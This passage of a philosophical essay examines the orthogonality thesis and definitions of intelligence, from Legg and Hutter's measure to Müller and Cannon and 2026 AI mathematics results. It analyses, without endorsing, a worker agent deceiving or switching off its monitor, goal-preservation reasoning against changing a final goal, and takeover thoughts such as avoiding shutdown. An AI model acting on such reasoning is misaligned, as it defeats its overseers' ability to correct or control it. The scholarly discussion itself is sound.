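
### A score for intelligence

Legg and Hutter turned the theory into a measure of intelligence. They started from an informal definition, an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and arrived at this formula:

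$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

The symbols mean the following:

- $\pi$ is the agent, described by the probability that it takes each possible action after each possible history.
- $\mu$ is an environment, including its rule for giving out rewards.
- $E$ is the set of all computable environments whose total reward can never exceed 1.
- $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes $\mu$ on a chosen reference machine. Its name is Kolmogorov complexity.
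- $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the total reward that the agent can expect to earn in $\mu$.
- $\Upsilon(\pi)$, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's score.

AIXI has the highest possible score by construction. Legg and Hutter also discuss Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played chess at world-champion level. Its score would be very low, because it would get a lot of reward in the chess environment and very little in any other. A crude program that only keeps a table of which actions have led to reward would score higher, because it would learn simple patterns in almost any environment.

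This seems right for Deep Blue, which could only play chess. It is less convincing for a capable agent that doesn't care about the reward. In a simple example with three environments, the first has a weight of 0.5 and rewards making paperclips, the second has a weight of 0.25 and rewards making staples, and the third has a weight of 0.125 and rewards winning at chess.

| Environment | Weight | Reward-seeking agent | Paperclip agent | Same skills, but seeking reward |
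|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards paperclips | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Rewards staples | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Rewards chess wins | 0.125 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Weighted total | | 0.7 | 0.45 | 0.79 |

The paperclip agent scores 0.45, and the less skilled reward-seeker scores 0.7. The paperclip agent would have scored 0.79 with the same skills if it had wanted reward, so the gap between 0.45 and 0.79 comes entirely from its goal. It might understand chess but use the pieces as raw material. If the third environment, rather than the first, rewarded making paperclips, the agent's score would drop to about 0.11, though its abilities would be the same.

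A low score could mean that an agent can't do something or that it has no reason to. A tester could separate the two by exchanging reward for paperclips. If the agent knew that every unit of reward would become a truckload of clips, it would have a reason to make staples and play chess as well as it could. Yudkowsky's story of the aliens who pay for paperclips uses the same kind of exchange in reverse. But the formula includes no such exchange, so it measures how well an agent pursues reward.

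Scoring each agent by its own utility function wouldn't solve the problem either, because an agent that got maximum utility from every outcome would get the maximum score without doing anything.

### The choice of reference machine

The score has another weakness, which also affects reward-seeking agents. The length of a program depends on the machine that runs it, much as the length of a sentence depends on the language. This hardly matters for measuring complexity, since changing the machine changes $K$ by at most a fixed number of bits. Changing the machine also adds only a limited number of errors in sequence prediction. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove that AIXI has no such guarantee.

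The main example is a "dogmatic" set of starting weights. The dogma can be any computable way of behaving, however foolish. The weights strongly favour an environment that looks normal while the agent follows the dogma, but gives no reward ever again after the agent first departs from it. An obedient agent never sees evidence against being in this environment, because the rewards would stop only if it disobeyed. If this environment has about 99% of the weight, the agent can expect a reward of at most 0.0099 from disobeying, since it would expect nothing in 99% of cases and can never get more than 1 in the rest. The agent therefore obeys as long as it expects a reward of more than 0.01 from following the dogma.

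If the dogma is to predict every third digit correctly in a string of zeros and ones and get the others wrong, AIXI will be right a third of the time, while random guessing would be right half the time. Leike and Hutter prove that an AIXI built on a bad machine can score close to the minimum on an ordinary one, and that any computable behaviour, including doing nothing, scores close to the maximum on some machine. In the example with three environments, weights of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 would put the paperclip agent ahead, with 0.81 against 0.8.

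Leike and Hutter call their machines unnatural, but we can't exclude them on that basis because nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural machine. Requiring that a machine can easily imitate an ordinary one wouldn't exclude them either, since the dogmatic machine with these numbers needs only about seven extra bits to do so. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a theory of intelligence relative to the choice of machine. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects simplicity as a justification for the measure's weights in the first place.

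The dogmatic agent fails because of its beliefs about what would happen if it tried something new, and those beliefs would keep it from exploring whatever its goal was. Adding exploration helps, but the known agent that does this has to try things it expects to be extremely harmful or dangerous. Good starting assumptions might therefore matter as much as skill at planning for a paperclip maximiser on an empty planet.

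### Measuring success at shared subgoals

Jessica Taylor proposes a measure of intelligence that doesn't depend on any one final goal. It rates an agent by its tendency to achieve convergent instrumental goals, the shared subgoals described in the previous section. Taylor thinks it is a mistake to call a paperclip maximiser stupid because it makes few staples. A paperclip maximiser and a staple maximiser would both want to harness the energy of stars, and both would get credit for doing it well. Like Legg and Hutter's measure, Taylor's considers the agent's record across many environments, so one unlucky failure does not make a good strategy unintelligent.

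In the three-environment example, this would remove the penalty for ignoring staples and chess. The paperclip agent would get credit for its steelworks and power stations, whatever it used them for.

Taylor offers this as a rough definition, and it has several weaknesses. First, the goal still affects the score. Suppose two agents plan equally well, but one wants endless paperclips and the other wants a quart of milk within the hour. The milk agent would score much lower even if it found the fastest route to the shop.

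The measure also suits some tasks badly, such as answering a mathematics question, which can take a single move and so leave no time to gather resources that would help later. Taylor regards tasks with many steps, such as inventing new technology, as more important. That is reasonable for judging whether an agent could build a civilisation, but less so for defining intelligence in general.

There is also no obvious way to weigh the shared subgoals against each other when, for example, an agent is excellent at gathering energy but poor at protecting itself. Gallow's results cast doubt on whether most possible goals favour technology or resources at all, so the list of subgoals would depend on which goals the tester had in mind.

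Finally, a successful paperclip maximiser is almost automatically intelligent under this definition, because industrialising a planet requires the abilities it measures. This doesn't make the definition wrong, but a critic who thinks intelligence includes judging one's own goals would not accept it as an argument.

### Armstrong's argument that such agents can exist

None of these measures shows whether a highly capable agent with a given goal could exist under ordinary physical limits. In *General purpose intelligence*, Stuart Armstrong tries to get from AIXI to a feasible agent. He assumes that human-level AI is possible and defines intelligence as effectiveness at achieving goals in general situations. Much as Bostrom does, he makes exceptions for goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals that are too complex to use.

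The argument starts with a goal G and an agent like AIXI that has unlimited resources and pursues G. This agent must design another agent that could exist in the real world and would pursue G as effectively as possible. The designer should succeed because it is vastly intelligent. The designer itself is impossible, but this doesn't matter because the thought experiment is only meant to show that a suitable design exists.

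Armstrong then turns the argument round. Someone who thinks that no highly capable agent could have goal G must, he says, accept all of these claims:

1. No efficient real-world algorithm with goal G can exist.
2. A being with goal G and unlimited intelligence, time and resources would fail to design one.
3. A highly motivated human society would also fail to design one, even with a million years and enormous resources.
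4. A rich human society that was highly motivated to achieve G could not achieve it.
5. No alien society could do so either.
6. No pattern of rewards in training could produce a highly efficient agent that pursues G.
7. No evolutionary or environmental pressure could produce one.

He considers all seven claims extraordinarily strong, and thinks the fourth contradicts everything we know about human nature. People can be persuaded or forced to work very hard for strange ends. The argument requires only that a society could organise itself around one aim, not that any real society has done so.

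Some of the claims are easier for a critic to reject than others. A society that made paperclips because someone threatened to destroy it would be pursuing G only as a means. It would still want to survive, and its members would want all the usual things. A critic could accept that this society would succeed but deny that an agent with paperclips as its final goal could do as well. On that view, claim 4 wouldn't follow from claim 1.

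An earlier draft of *General purpose intelligence* offers a way to close this gap. Armstrong imagines a person who will do almost anything because someone is holding a gun to their head. He combines the threatened worker and the gunman into a single algorithm. The gunman can be a simple program that measures progress towards G and punishes or erases the worker if progress stops. The worker needs general intelligence and a strong wish to survive. Seen from outside, the whole system pursues G with all the worker's ability.

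This seems to work if the simple part can measure progress reliably. If it can't, the worker has a reason to deceive it or switch it off, and the system might stop pursuing G as soon as the worker learns how. Someone could object that the system contains two agents, and that the intelligent one doesn't have goal G. That objection matters more to which agents we should call intelligent than to what the system could build.

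The thought experiment about the designer has its own gap, because even the best feasible design for G might be mediocre, and whether it is mediocre is the point in dispute. A limited range of feasible designs guarantees only that one of them is at least as good for G as all the others. The designer might also do better by building an agent with a different final goal. For example, an agent that loves learning for its own sake might discover more metallurgy, and so produce more clips, than one that cares only about clips. The argument works only if an agent that actually has G can come close to the best feasible performance. Christiano's doubts about efficiency, described earlier, apply to this step.

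Armstrong also assumes that the goal is measurable, so an agent can be rewarded for bringing about states that further it. In a footnote he acknowledges that measuring a goal raises subtle problems about connecting symbols to things in the world, but he sets them aside. His claim that AIXI is more successful than any other agent relies on Hutter's optimality results, which Leike and Hutter later showed depend on the choice of universal Turing machine.

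The argument makes a good case that such an agent is possible, especially with a goal like making paperclips, since people plainly could do the work and count the results. It doesn't show that anyone is likely to build such an agent, or that the agent would keep its goal. Armstrong says his arguments do not prove the thesis for agents that people could build, though he thinks they make it more likely.

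### What an agent with long plans has to know

Armstrong's argument does not cover what a feasible agent would contain. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) gives part of the answer. It proves that if an agent is good enough at reaching many different multi-step goals, an accurate model of how its environment works can be recovered from its behaviour, even if nobody designed it to have one.

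The theorem applies to environments that meet these conditions:

- There is a finite number of states, and at least two actions.
- The agent can get from any state to any other.
- The chance that an action leads to a given result never changes.
- The agent can see the complete state of the environment.

Let $P$ be the true probability that an action in one state leads to another, and let $\hat{P}$ be the estimate that someone could extract from the agent's choices. The agent can handle goals with up to $n$ steps, where $n$ is more than 1. Its failure rate $\delta$ is measured against the best possible agent. With a rate of 0.1, for example, it succeeds at least 90% as often as the best agent would. Then

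$$\left|\hat{P} - P\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

Suppose $P$ is 0.5 and $\delta$ is 0.1. The estimate could be wrong by up to about 0.24 if the agent can handle goals of 11 steps, 0.07 for 101 steps, and 0.02 for 1,001 steps. An agent that could handle 1,001 steps but succeeded only a tenth as often as the best one would still have to encode the probability to within 0.07.

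In the proof, the agent chooses between two incompatible goals. For example, an agent that has to fire a furnace 100 times can aim for either at most $r$ successful firings or more than $r$. A competent agent aims for more than $r$ when $r$ is low and switches to at most $r$ when $r$ is high. If it switches when $r$ is around 70, an observer can infer that each firing has about a 70% chance of success. The observer could reconstruct the whole model by repeating this for every state, action and result, without looking inside the agent.

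An agent that only ever has to take one step doesn't need to know how likely each action is to work, only which is most likely to. Suppose it has two buttons and wants a light to come on immediately. It would press the same button whether the chances of success were 90% and 60% or 51% and 50%. Richens and colleagues prove that one can learn nothing about the size of any of these probabilities from the choices of a perfect agent of this kind. The sizes matter in a long plan, because the agent has to decide whether a reliable route with ten steps is better than a risky one with three, and small errors in its estimates build up along the way.

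The theorem requires competence at many goals. A paperclip maximiser has only one final goal, but it has to reach thousands of subgoals on the way, from finding ore to repairing a bridge, often in an order that it could not have foreseen. If its planning system can reach whatever subgoals come up, the theorem applies to that system. The theorem would not apply to an agent that completed a single long task by following a memorised recipe, but a recipe works only if nothing unexpected happens, and nobody could write one for industrialising an empty planet.

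Richens and colleagues also point out that an agent could in principle use an accurate world model to plan for any well-defined objective, not just the goals that made the model necessary. A paperclip maximiser could use its knowledge of steel equally well to make staples. This supports Yudkowsky's point that how to make paperclips is a factual question.

Richens and colleagues tested the result in a small random environment with 20 states and five actions. They trained agents on records of random behaviour and then extracted a model of the environment from each agent's choices. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply. The extracted models were still accurate on average and became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

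The guarantee is weak for rare events. If an accident has a 1% chance of happening, an agent with a failure rate of 0.1 on goals of 101 steps could misjudge that chance by nearly 1.5 percentage points, so it might treat the accident as impossible and still meet the required standard. The theorem shows that the agent contains the information in a world model, but not that the agent uses this information to plan. A follow-up, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), extends the result to environments that the agent can only partly observe.

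The condition that probabilities never change is harder to reconcile with building a civilisation, because the agent's own mines and railways would alter its surroundings. According to related work that Richens and colleagues cite, an agent that can adapt to enough such changes must have learned what causes what. If a gauge always reads high when a furnace is hot, an agent can predict one from the other without knowing which is the cause. But once it starts replacing gauges and redesigning furnaces, it needs to know that changing the gauge won't heat the furnace.

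## Definitions of intelligence that require choosing one's own goals

The models described so far start with a goal and evaluate how well an agent can pursue it. Bostrom's and Armstrong's definitions of intelligence also take the goal as given. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) lists other such definitions. According to the paper, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, two AI researchers, treat intelligence as a measure of how well an agent accomplishes a range of different goals. By all of these definitions, a paperclip maximiser is intelligent if it is good enough at achieving its goal.

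The same list includes a definition by Roli and colleagues, who say that a truly general AI would have to identify and refine its own goals without human help. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) similarly treats the ability to set one's own objectives across many domains as part of being general. A paperclip maximiser sets its own subgoals, so these definitions exclude it only if they refer to final goals. Some authors do mean final goals, for various reasons.

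### Intelligence as forming the problem

In *Open Ended Intelligence* (2015), David Weinbaum and Viktoras Veitas argue that giving an agent a goal means giving it a problem to solve. Something must have picked out that problem first, and they think picking it out takes a kind of intelligence that the usual definitions overlook.

They consider whether a "universal goal" could solve this, much as AIXI's hypotheses cover every computable environment. They reject the idea as absurd, because anything an agent did for one part of such a goal would harm another. Iron used for paperclips, for instance, can't also be used for staples. Although an agent needs a particular goal to act intelligently at all, having one makes it partial.

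Weinbaum and Veitas also object that the usual model assumes a fixed environment, which the agent only has to discover. Two agents may meet without knowing each other's goals, and those goals may take shape as they interact. For example, a mining company and a village might each work out what they want only while negotiating.

They therefore propose a different concept, open-ended intelligence, which is the process by which agents, their problems and their goals come into being. One example is an argument between people who have to act together. The outcome isn't settled in advance, and any agreement shapes how the people deal with each other later. Another example is natural evolution, in which every organism embodies solutions to problems that become apparent only once the organism exists. They think evolution deserves the name "General Intelligence" more than anything else does.

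By this standard, an engineer who designs an excellent bridge to someone else's specification shows little open-ended intelligence, while evolution, which has no plans, shows a great deal. The concept is therefore a poor guide to what an individual agent can build, and Weinbaum and Veitas describe it as complementary to the usual one. A paperclip maximiser could be highly intelligent in the usual sense. It would also have to form problems for itself, such as how to keep its best mine from flooding, because nobody would point them out. But it would take up a problem unrelated to paperclips only if it saw some use in doing so.

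*Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension* (2026) defines an open-ended intelligent system as one that must repeatedly transform both how it represents the world and its own purposes. A paperclip maximiser could transform how it represents the world, for example by replacing its whole theory of metals, but its purpose is fixed by definition.

### Goertzel's atom bomb

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel once defined intelligence as the ability to achieve complex goals in complex environments. In *Open-Ended Motivations*, he prefers a version of Weinbaum's idea, in which an intelligent system can maintain itself as an individual and transform itself into something beyond what it currently is, in unpredictable situations and with limited resources.

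Goertzel argues that no generally intelligent system would try to cover the universe with paperclips, because success would destroy the system. He doesn't say a paperclip maximiser is impossible, but he would classify it as "a rogue physical process analogous to an atom bomb" rather than a general intelligence.

The point about self-destruction applies only to the end of the project. Until then, a paperclip maximiser needs its factories and computers, and if its goal includes how long each clip lasts, it also needs something to guard and repair the clips. It could therefore meet the first half of Goertzel's definition for billions of years. It would fail the second half, because it could change its body and methods but not its goal. The comparison with a bomb captures how destructive the agent might be, but the agent would repair its own equipment, which a bomb does not do.

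Goertzel also objects to the way expected utility reduces everything to one number. Suppose that damming a river would gain 1,000 clips in half of the scenarios an agent considers and lose 900 in the other half, for an average gain of 50. Goertzel would have the agent keep both sets of scenarios in mind, because thinking about them might lead it to redefine the action or even the reward. An agent that maximises expected utility also has a reason to keep both in mind. If it could find out beforehand whether the dam would gain or lose clips, it would build only in the good cases and gain 500 clips on average. It could also redesign the dam, but it could not redefine the reward.

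In an earlier article, *Superintelligence*, Goertzel (2015) makes two claims about how an agent with a fixed final goal would perform. The first is that an agent that insists on passing its utility function to its successors would probably lose a struggle with one that doesn't care what its successors want, because it has fewer successor designs to choose from. The second is that it would never develop as a child does. Children learn new skills as they grow, but they also become interested in fundamentally different things. The second claim is nearly true by definition, since an agent with a fixed final goal can't acquire a new one. The first is a real prediction, but it is about competition, and an agent could build a great deal before losing to a rival.

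### Definitions that tie goals to intelligence but let them stay fixed

Some critics of the orthogonality thesis don't claim that intelligence requires goals to change. Heylighen argues that evolved intelligence is inherently value-laden, because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. A paperclip maximiser's goal would similarly guide its learning, leading it to study steel before music. The argument supports the view that a mind needs some values to guide its learning, but not that it must revise them.

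*What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025) also rejects the separation of goals from intelligence. It adopts the AI researcher Pei Wang's definition of intelligence as adaptation with limited resources, and it treats an agent's body as implying a set of goals. An agent that kept adapting its mines and furnaces to new conditions could meet Wang's definition without changing its final goal.

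*Bounded Alignment* (2025) defines general intelligence as an autonomous agent's ability to exploit its environment creatively and opportunistically in almost any situation, including extremely novel ones. The agent must do this on its own behalf, though it may not know its own utility function. A paperclip maximiser that wanted paperclips for their own sake might qualify, but a factory system with the same skills would not if it made paperclips only because a customer had ordered them.

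### Deutsch on thinking and explanation

In *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), the physicist David Deutsch makes a bolder claim about what a fixed goal prevents. He reserves the word "thinking" for processes that can create explanations. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, he holds that people create explanations by guessing and then criticising their guesses. Updating probabilities on evidence is not enough, because this only ranks hypotheses that someone has already thought of.

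David Deutsch contrasts thinking beings with chess programs. He says every improvement in these programs since Alan Turing's first design in 1948 has come from restricting them more narrowly to moves that are likely to lead to a fixed goal. A thinking being, he argues, could also decide not to win, or invent a new game halfway through. Its search for understanding has no predetermined objective, because "objectives are ideas like any others" and it creates and improves them as it goes. The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* quotes him as saying that human thinking is primarily about choosing motivations.

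Deutsch predicts that a mind whose creativity is forced into a "monomaniacal channel" will be worse at overcoming unforeseen difficulties. His evidence is that prehistoric people had the brains to innovate for hundreds of thousands of years but hardly did so. He thinks their cultures trained them to conform so thoroughly that they could not even want anything new. The writer Matt Ridley emphasises population, but Deutsch thinks it has never been the biggest factor in the rate of progress. If an attempt to build a thinking machine failed in the same way as those cultures, he would expect it to stagnate rather than turn the planet into paperclips.

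The comparison with prehistory has a problem even if Deutsch is right about why prehistoric cultures rarely innovated. The cultures he describes punished people for doing things in new ways, so their goal of conformity ruled out innovation. A paperclip maximiser would have good reason to look for new ways of making steel, because making as many paperclips as possible requires innovation.

Deutsch's point about hypotheses is harder to answer. AIXI avoids the problem by starting with every computable hypothesis, but a bounded agent can't do that and has to come up with new ideas. Deutsch thinks the whole space of ideas must be open to such an agent, since nobody can tell in advance which ones it will need. But an agent can consider an idea without adopting it. A novelist can work out how a murderer would plan a crime without wanting to kill anyone, and a paperclip maximiser could understand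 why people find paperclips trivial while still wanting more of them. Deutsch's conclusion follows only if an agent that is free to criticise every other idea would inevitably revise its final goal too.

### Doubt, self-reflection and ethics

A LessWrong essay, *On the Impossibility of Intelligent Paperclip Maximizers*, begins with a thought experiment. Put every algorithm that can run on finite hardware into a robot body in a simulated Earth, wait a long time, and select whichever algorithm makes the most paperclips on average. The essay argues that the winner would be a collection of narrow systems and not a general intelligence, because it would lack several things:

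- It could not doubt its goal or ask why it is pursuing it.
- It would have to ignore ethics or else regard making paperclips as a highly ethical pursuit, so it would be poor at ethical thinking.
- It could not recognise how little it knows about moral questions.
- It would be unable to connect ideas freely, since some connections might count against its goal.
- It would have no coherent picture of its place in the universe.

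The essay accepts that any one of these gaps might have a quick fix that hardly affects performance. But it argues that an agent with all of them would be badly limited, because blocking some lines of thought creates blind spots whose effects nobody can predict.

Several of the gaps disappear if understanding something is different from caring about it. A paperclip maximiser that buys coal from people needs to know what they consider fair, what would outrage them and which promises they expect it to keep. It might pass an ethics exam and still not care about the answers. In the discussion below the essay, its author argues that suffering is objectively bad, whoever experiences it. A commenter replies that nobody has to care about something just because it is objectively true, and asks whether psychopaths' problem is really that they aren't clever enough to know that other people dislike pain.

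In the same discussion, the author predicts that a robot army run by narrow systems would generally lose to an army run by a true general intelligence that processed information just as fast. General intelligence helps in unforeseen ways, such as in logistics and seeing how distant events are connected. Another commenter replies that the best AI for winning a war presumably wouldn't need to question whether to win it.

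The prediction is also hard to reconcile with the thought experiment. If general intelligence is such an advantage in a complicated world, it should help with making paperclips too, and the contest should select a general intelligence. The author could answer that a general intelligence would abandon the goal. Then it would lose the contest because it had stopped trying to make paperclips, and the result would not show whether an agent with a fixed goal could do the work.

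### The reply that the dispute is about a word

The standard reply to all these definitions is that renaming an agent doesn't change what it can build. If everyone called the paperclip maximiser an optimiser instead of calling it intelligent, its steelworks would still produce as much steel. In response to *On the Impossibility of Intelligent Paperclip Maximizers*, a commenter makes the similar point that most people use "artificial general intelligence" to mean a system that can solve many kinds of problems in many environments, and that such a system might be unable to question its final goal. The change of name wouldn't affect Armstrong's argument either, because the claims he lists are about whether an efficient algorithm with a given goal can exist.

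A definition of intelligence that requires choosing one's own goals doesn't by itself show that a fixed-goal agent would be harmless or incompetent. But classifications can sometimes lead to correct predictions. For example, someone who knows that a whale is a mammal can predict that it will have to come up for air. Similarly, the ability to choose final goals might go together with the ability to make discoveries, but a definition can't establish that it does.

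One way to separate claims about an agent's abilities from claims about the meaning of "intelligent" is to leave out the word and say what the agent would fail to do. For example, "a paperclip maximiser could never discover how to smelt iron" is a claim about ability that could turn out to be false. A critic who is unwilling to make any such claim is disagreeing only about the word.

| Author or work | What intelligence is | Does a fixed-goal agent qualify? | What it supposedly could not do |
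|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning | Yes | No prediction |
| Armstrong | Effectiveness at achieving goals in general situations | Yes | No prediction |
| Legg and Hutter | Achieving goals in a wide range of environments | Yes, but it scores poorly if it doesn't care about the rewards | No prediction |
| Wang | Adaptation with limited resources | Yes, if it keeps adapting its methods | No prediction |
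| *Bounded Alignment* | Exploiting the environment on one's own behalf | Yes, if the goal is its own | No prediction |
| Weinbaum and Veitas | The process that forms agents, problems and goals | Only in the usual, narrower sense | Form problems without a goal already in place |
| *Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension* | Repeatedly transforming one's representations and purposes | No | Transform its purposes, which is true by definition |
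| Goertzel | Surviving as an individual and growing beyond one's present self | No | Beat rivals that don't preserve their goals |
| Deutsch | Creating explanations, with objectives of one's own | No | Create new explanations or cope well with unforeseen difficulties |
| *On the Impossibility of Intelligent Paperclip Maximizers* | Broad thinking that includes doubt, self-reflection and ethics | No | Win against an agent that can question its goals |

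### Deutsch's prediction and the mathematics of 2026

Of these predictions, Deutsch's matters most for whether a fixed-goal agent could build a civilisation, because an agent that can't create explanations would struggle with science. Recent results in mathematics partly test his prediction, because AI systems produced them while working on problems people had set.

The most famous is the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about how the prime numbers are distributed. Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859, and mathematicians had tried to prove it ever since (Kit Yates, 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*). In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, proved it with the company's AI system Claude. The proof is written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, and runs to 17 million lines (Alberto Romero,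 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*). Alpöge also tried to produce a version for human readers, but it passed 250,000 pages and he called it unreadable.

A proof of that size must have involved many difficulties that nobody foresaw, so a system working towards a set objective can evidently overcome them. It is less clear whether the proof involved any new explanations. Romero writes that we now know the hypothesis is true without knowing the "hows" or "whys". Deutsch could accept the proof and still say that Claude hadn't explained anything.

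The mathematician Kevin Buzzard told Fortune (2026) that people understand a result when they have absorbed the idea behind it well enough to work it out again themselves. Anyone told that 131 × 137 is four million can reject the answer without calculating, because the product of two odd numbers is never even. That idea covers infinitely many multiplications. Similarly, a paperclip maximiser that knew why steel becomes brittle in the cold could predict how a new alloy would behave, while one with only a list of past breakages would have to test it. The maximiser therefore has a reason to want explanations, so Deutsch must be claiming that it could not create them.

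*Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, by Benjamin Collas (2026), goes further than Deutsch and describes theorems and proofs as the residue of mathematics and human understanding as its real product. That may be a good account of why people do mathematics, but a paperclip maximiser could use ideas that no human understood to run its furnaces.

Another result is better evidence of new ideas. The mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among a given number of points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. An OpenAI model showed that the number can be higher than he thought. Physics World quotes OpenAI as saying that the model used unexpected ideas from algebraic number theory, a field that seems to have little to do with the question. The number theorist Arul Shankar said that the proof shows current models can have "original ingenious ideas" and carry them through. This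 is hard to reconcile with a strong version of Deutsch's prediction, that a system working on a set problem could never find a new reason why something is true.

A weaker version is still plausible. In *What Is Creativity?*, Federico Aschieri distinguishes solving problems by analysing and modifying known concepts, which he says leading AI models now do extremely well, from creating new concepts that are worthwhile in their own right. Using number theory on a geometric problem could be brilliant work of the first kind. Noam Brown of OpenAI, quoted in The Algorithmic Bridge, said earlier in 2026 that the company's Astra model was not building new branches of mathematics. The mathematician Timothy Gowers wrote in September, as reported in The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs*, that when experts look closely at AI successes, they tend to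 find an approach that wasn't especially novel and that a suitable expert could have found with a small hint. He suspects this is partly because published proofs leave out the dead ends and the thinking behind them, so the models' training data rarely shows how people search. If he is right, the weakness comes partly from that data, and an agent with many goals trained on the same data would share it.

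People also chose the main problems. A colleague suggested the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when a calculation made with polynomials can be reversed, and Alpöge and Claude disproved it in July, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*. Anthropic also gave Claude a one-line statement of Fermat's Last Theorem, which mathematicians had already proved, and asked for a proof that a computer could check. A team of Claude agents finished it in eleven days, largely on their own. According to Anthropic, the agents kept a map of the smaller theorems they needed and used it to decide which to attempt next. So the agents chose many subgoals while working towards a goal that Anthropic had set.

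While working on the Riemann hypothesis, Claude also found a new result that nobody had asked for about the zeta function, the function that the hypothesis concerns. Anthropic described the result in August, before the hypothesis was settled. Claude offered to write it up and recommended that a human number theorist check it. An agent pursuing one goal can evidently notice something else along the way. A paperclip maximiser would do the same with a discovery in chemistry if it expected the discovery to be useful.

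None of this directly tests a fixed-goal agent. Claude takes on different tasks for different people, and success at a set task doesn't show that it has one final goal or that it would keep one for a thousand years. It also learned from mathematics that people had developed for many reasons, including curiosity, rivalry and a love of beauty. The team that worked on Fermat's Last Theorem built on large libraries of proofs that others had written in Lean. A paperclip maximiser on an empty planet would have no earlier work to build on, so it would have to invent the concepts it used.

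The Decoder reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked Deutsch whether he would be convinced that a future model was intelligent if it solved quantum gravity, the problem of reconciling quantum theory with gravity, and could explain how it had done so and why it had picked that problem. Deutsch said he would. A paperclip maximiser might be able to pass this test. It could truthfully say that it chose quantum gravity because a better theory of matter and energy might help it make more paperclips. Deutsch could reply that the agent never chose to want paperclips, but it would still have solved quantum gravity and explained why it picked the problem.

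## Whether an agent that can rethink its methods would also rethink its goal

To solve quantum gravity, an agent would probably have to question ideas that physicists have long taken for granted. It seems odd that such an agent would never question whether paperclips are worth making. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) argue that an agent whose intelligence is too narrow to examine its goal is also too narrow to take over the world, and that nothing would stop an agent with broad enough intelligence to take over the world from examining its goal.

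Müller and Cannon criticise an argument that AI could wipe out humanity. Its two premises are that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and that the orthogonality thesis is true. Müller and Cannon think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means different things in each. The first requires general intelligence, which is like human intelligence but greater, while the second requires instrumental intelligence, or skill at finding means to a given goal. The same problem applies to the claim that an agent with one fixed goal could build a civilisation, because that also takes more than skill at one set task.

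### The chess computer and the power supply

A chess program can play superbly without any information about the rest of the world, including what chess pieces look like. Omohundro's chess robot, by contrast, works out that it needs electricity, money and its own survival. Müller and Cannon point out that it can do this only by stepping outside the "frame" of the game, the set of things it treats as relevant. People step outside the frame easily. For example, an adult playing chess with a young child might decide that the point is for both of them to have fun, and let the child win.

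Müller and Cannon compare the two kinds of intelligence to a foot soldier and a general. The soldier looks for good ways to follow orders, and his problem of how to fight and stay alive changes little. The general has to keep working out what the problem is as the battle changes, and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. An AI that could threaten humanity would have to be more like the general. Müller and Cannon see no reason why an agent that can decide which goals matter now couldn't also ask whether its ultimate goal matters.

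But the general never asks whether she should win the war. She judges each battle by whether it helps her win, so she can be very good at reframing problems without reconsidering that goal.

Their other example is a vastly improved version of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. If the usual picture of a superintelligent AI is right, they say, some thoughts are open to this machine and others are closed:

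| Supposedly open | Supposedly closed |
|---|---|
| I can win by bribing my opponent, so I will rob a bank | Winning by better play is more honourable than winning by bribery |
| I can't win if I am turned off | I am responsible for my actions |
| Dominating the world would improve my chances | Dominating the world might cause suffering and violate rights |
| Killing all humans would improve my chances | Killing all humans is bad, other things being equal |
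| | Some things matter more than my winning at Go |
| | Some goals are better than others |

Müller and Cannon think the line between the two columns is arbitrary. They ask why a machine that can realise that its power supply is relevant would not also realise that it should reflect on its goal.

### Why the current goal usually wins

One answer is that an agent can question a subgoal by testing it against the goal it serves, and that this sort of questioning naturally stops at the final goal. A paperclip maximiser can compare steel with aluminium as materials for paperclips, but it can't test paperclips in the same way because it has no further goal that they serve.

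In *Fully Autonomous AI* (2020), the philosopher Totschnig rejects what he calls the finality argument, which holds that a rational agent has no reason to change its final goal. According to the argument, the agent judges every action by its current final goal, and changing that goal normally makes the agent less likely to achieve it. Only a higher goal could justify the change, and a final goal by definition has no goal above it.

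This is also the reasoning behind goal preservation, the subgoal of keeping one's final goal unchanged. An agent with utility function $U$ should replace it only if

$$E[U \mid \text{switch}] > E[U \mid \text{keep}]$$

An agent deciding whether to change its goal uses its current utility function to evaluate both options. Suppose its goal is to make paperclips, and it expects to make 1,000 if it keeps that goal but only 10 if it switches to protecting ecosystems. It keeps its goal, however much its future self would have valued the ecosystems.

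Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to keep its goal. In one example, Ronya has the goal of eating cake whenever someone offers it to her. On Monday night she abandons the goal, and on Tuesday she turns down a slice. She never fails to pursue a goal that she has at the time. They don't predict that AIs will drop their goals, but claim only that doing so would not be instrumentally irrational.

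A critic of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* gives the example of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she will lose the goal after the first day unless she presses a button. The critic thinks she makes a mistake if she decides not to press it, because she still wants a blue wall when she decides, and her choice will prevent it.

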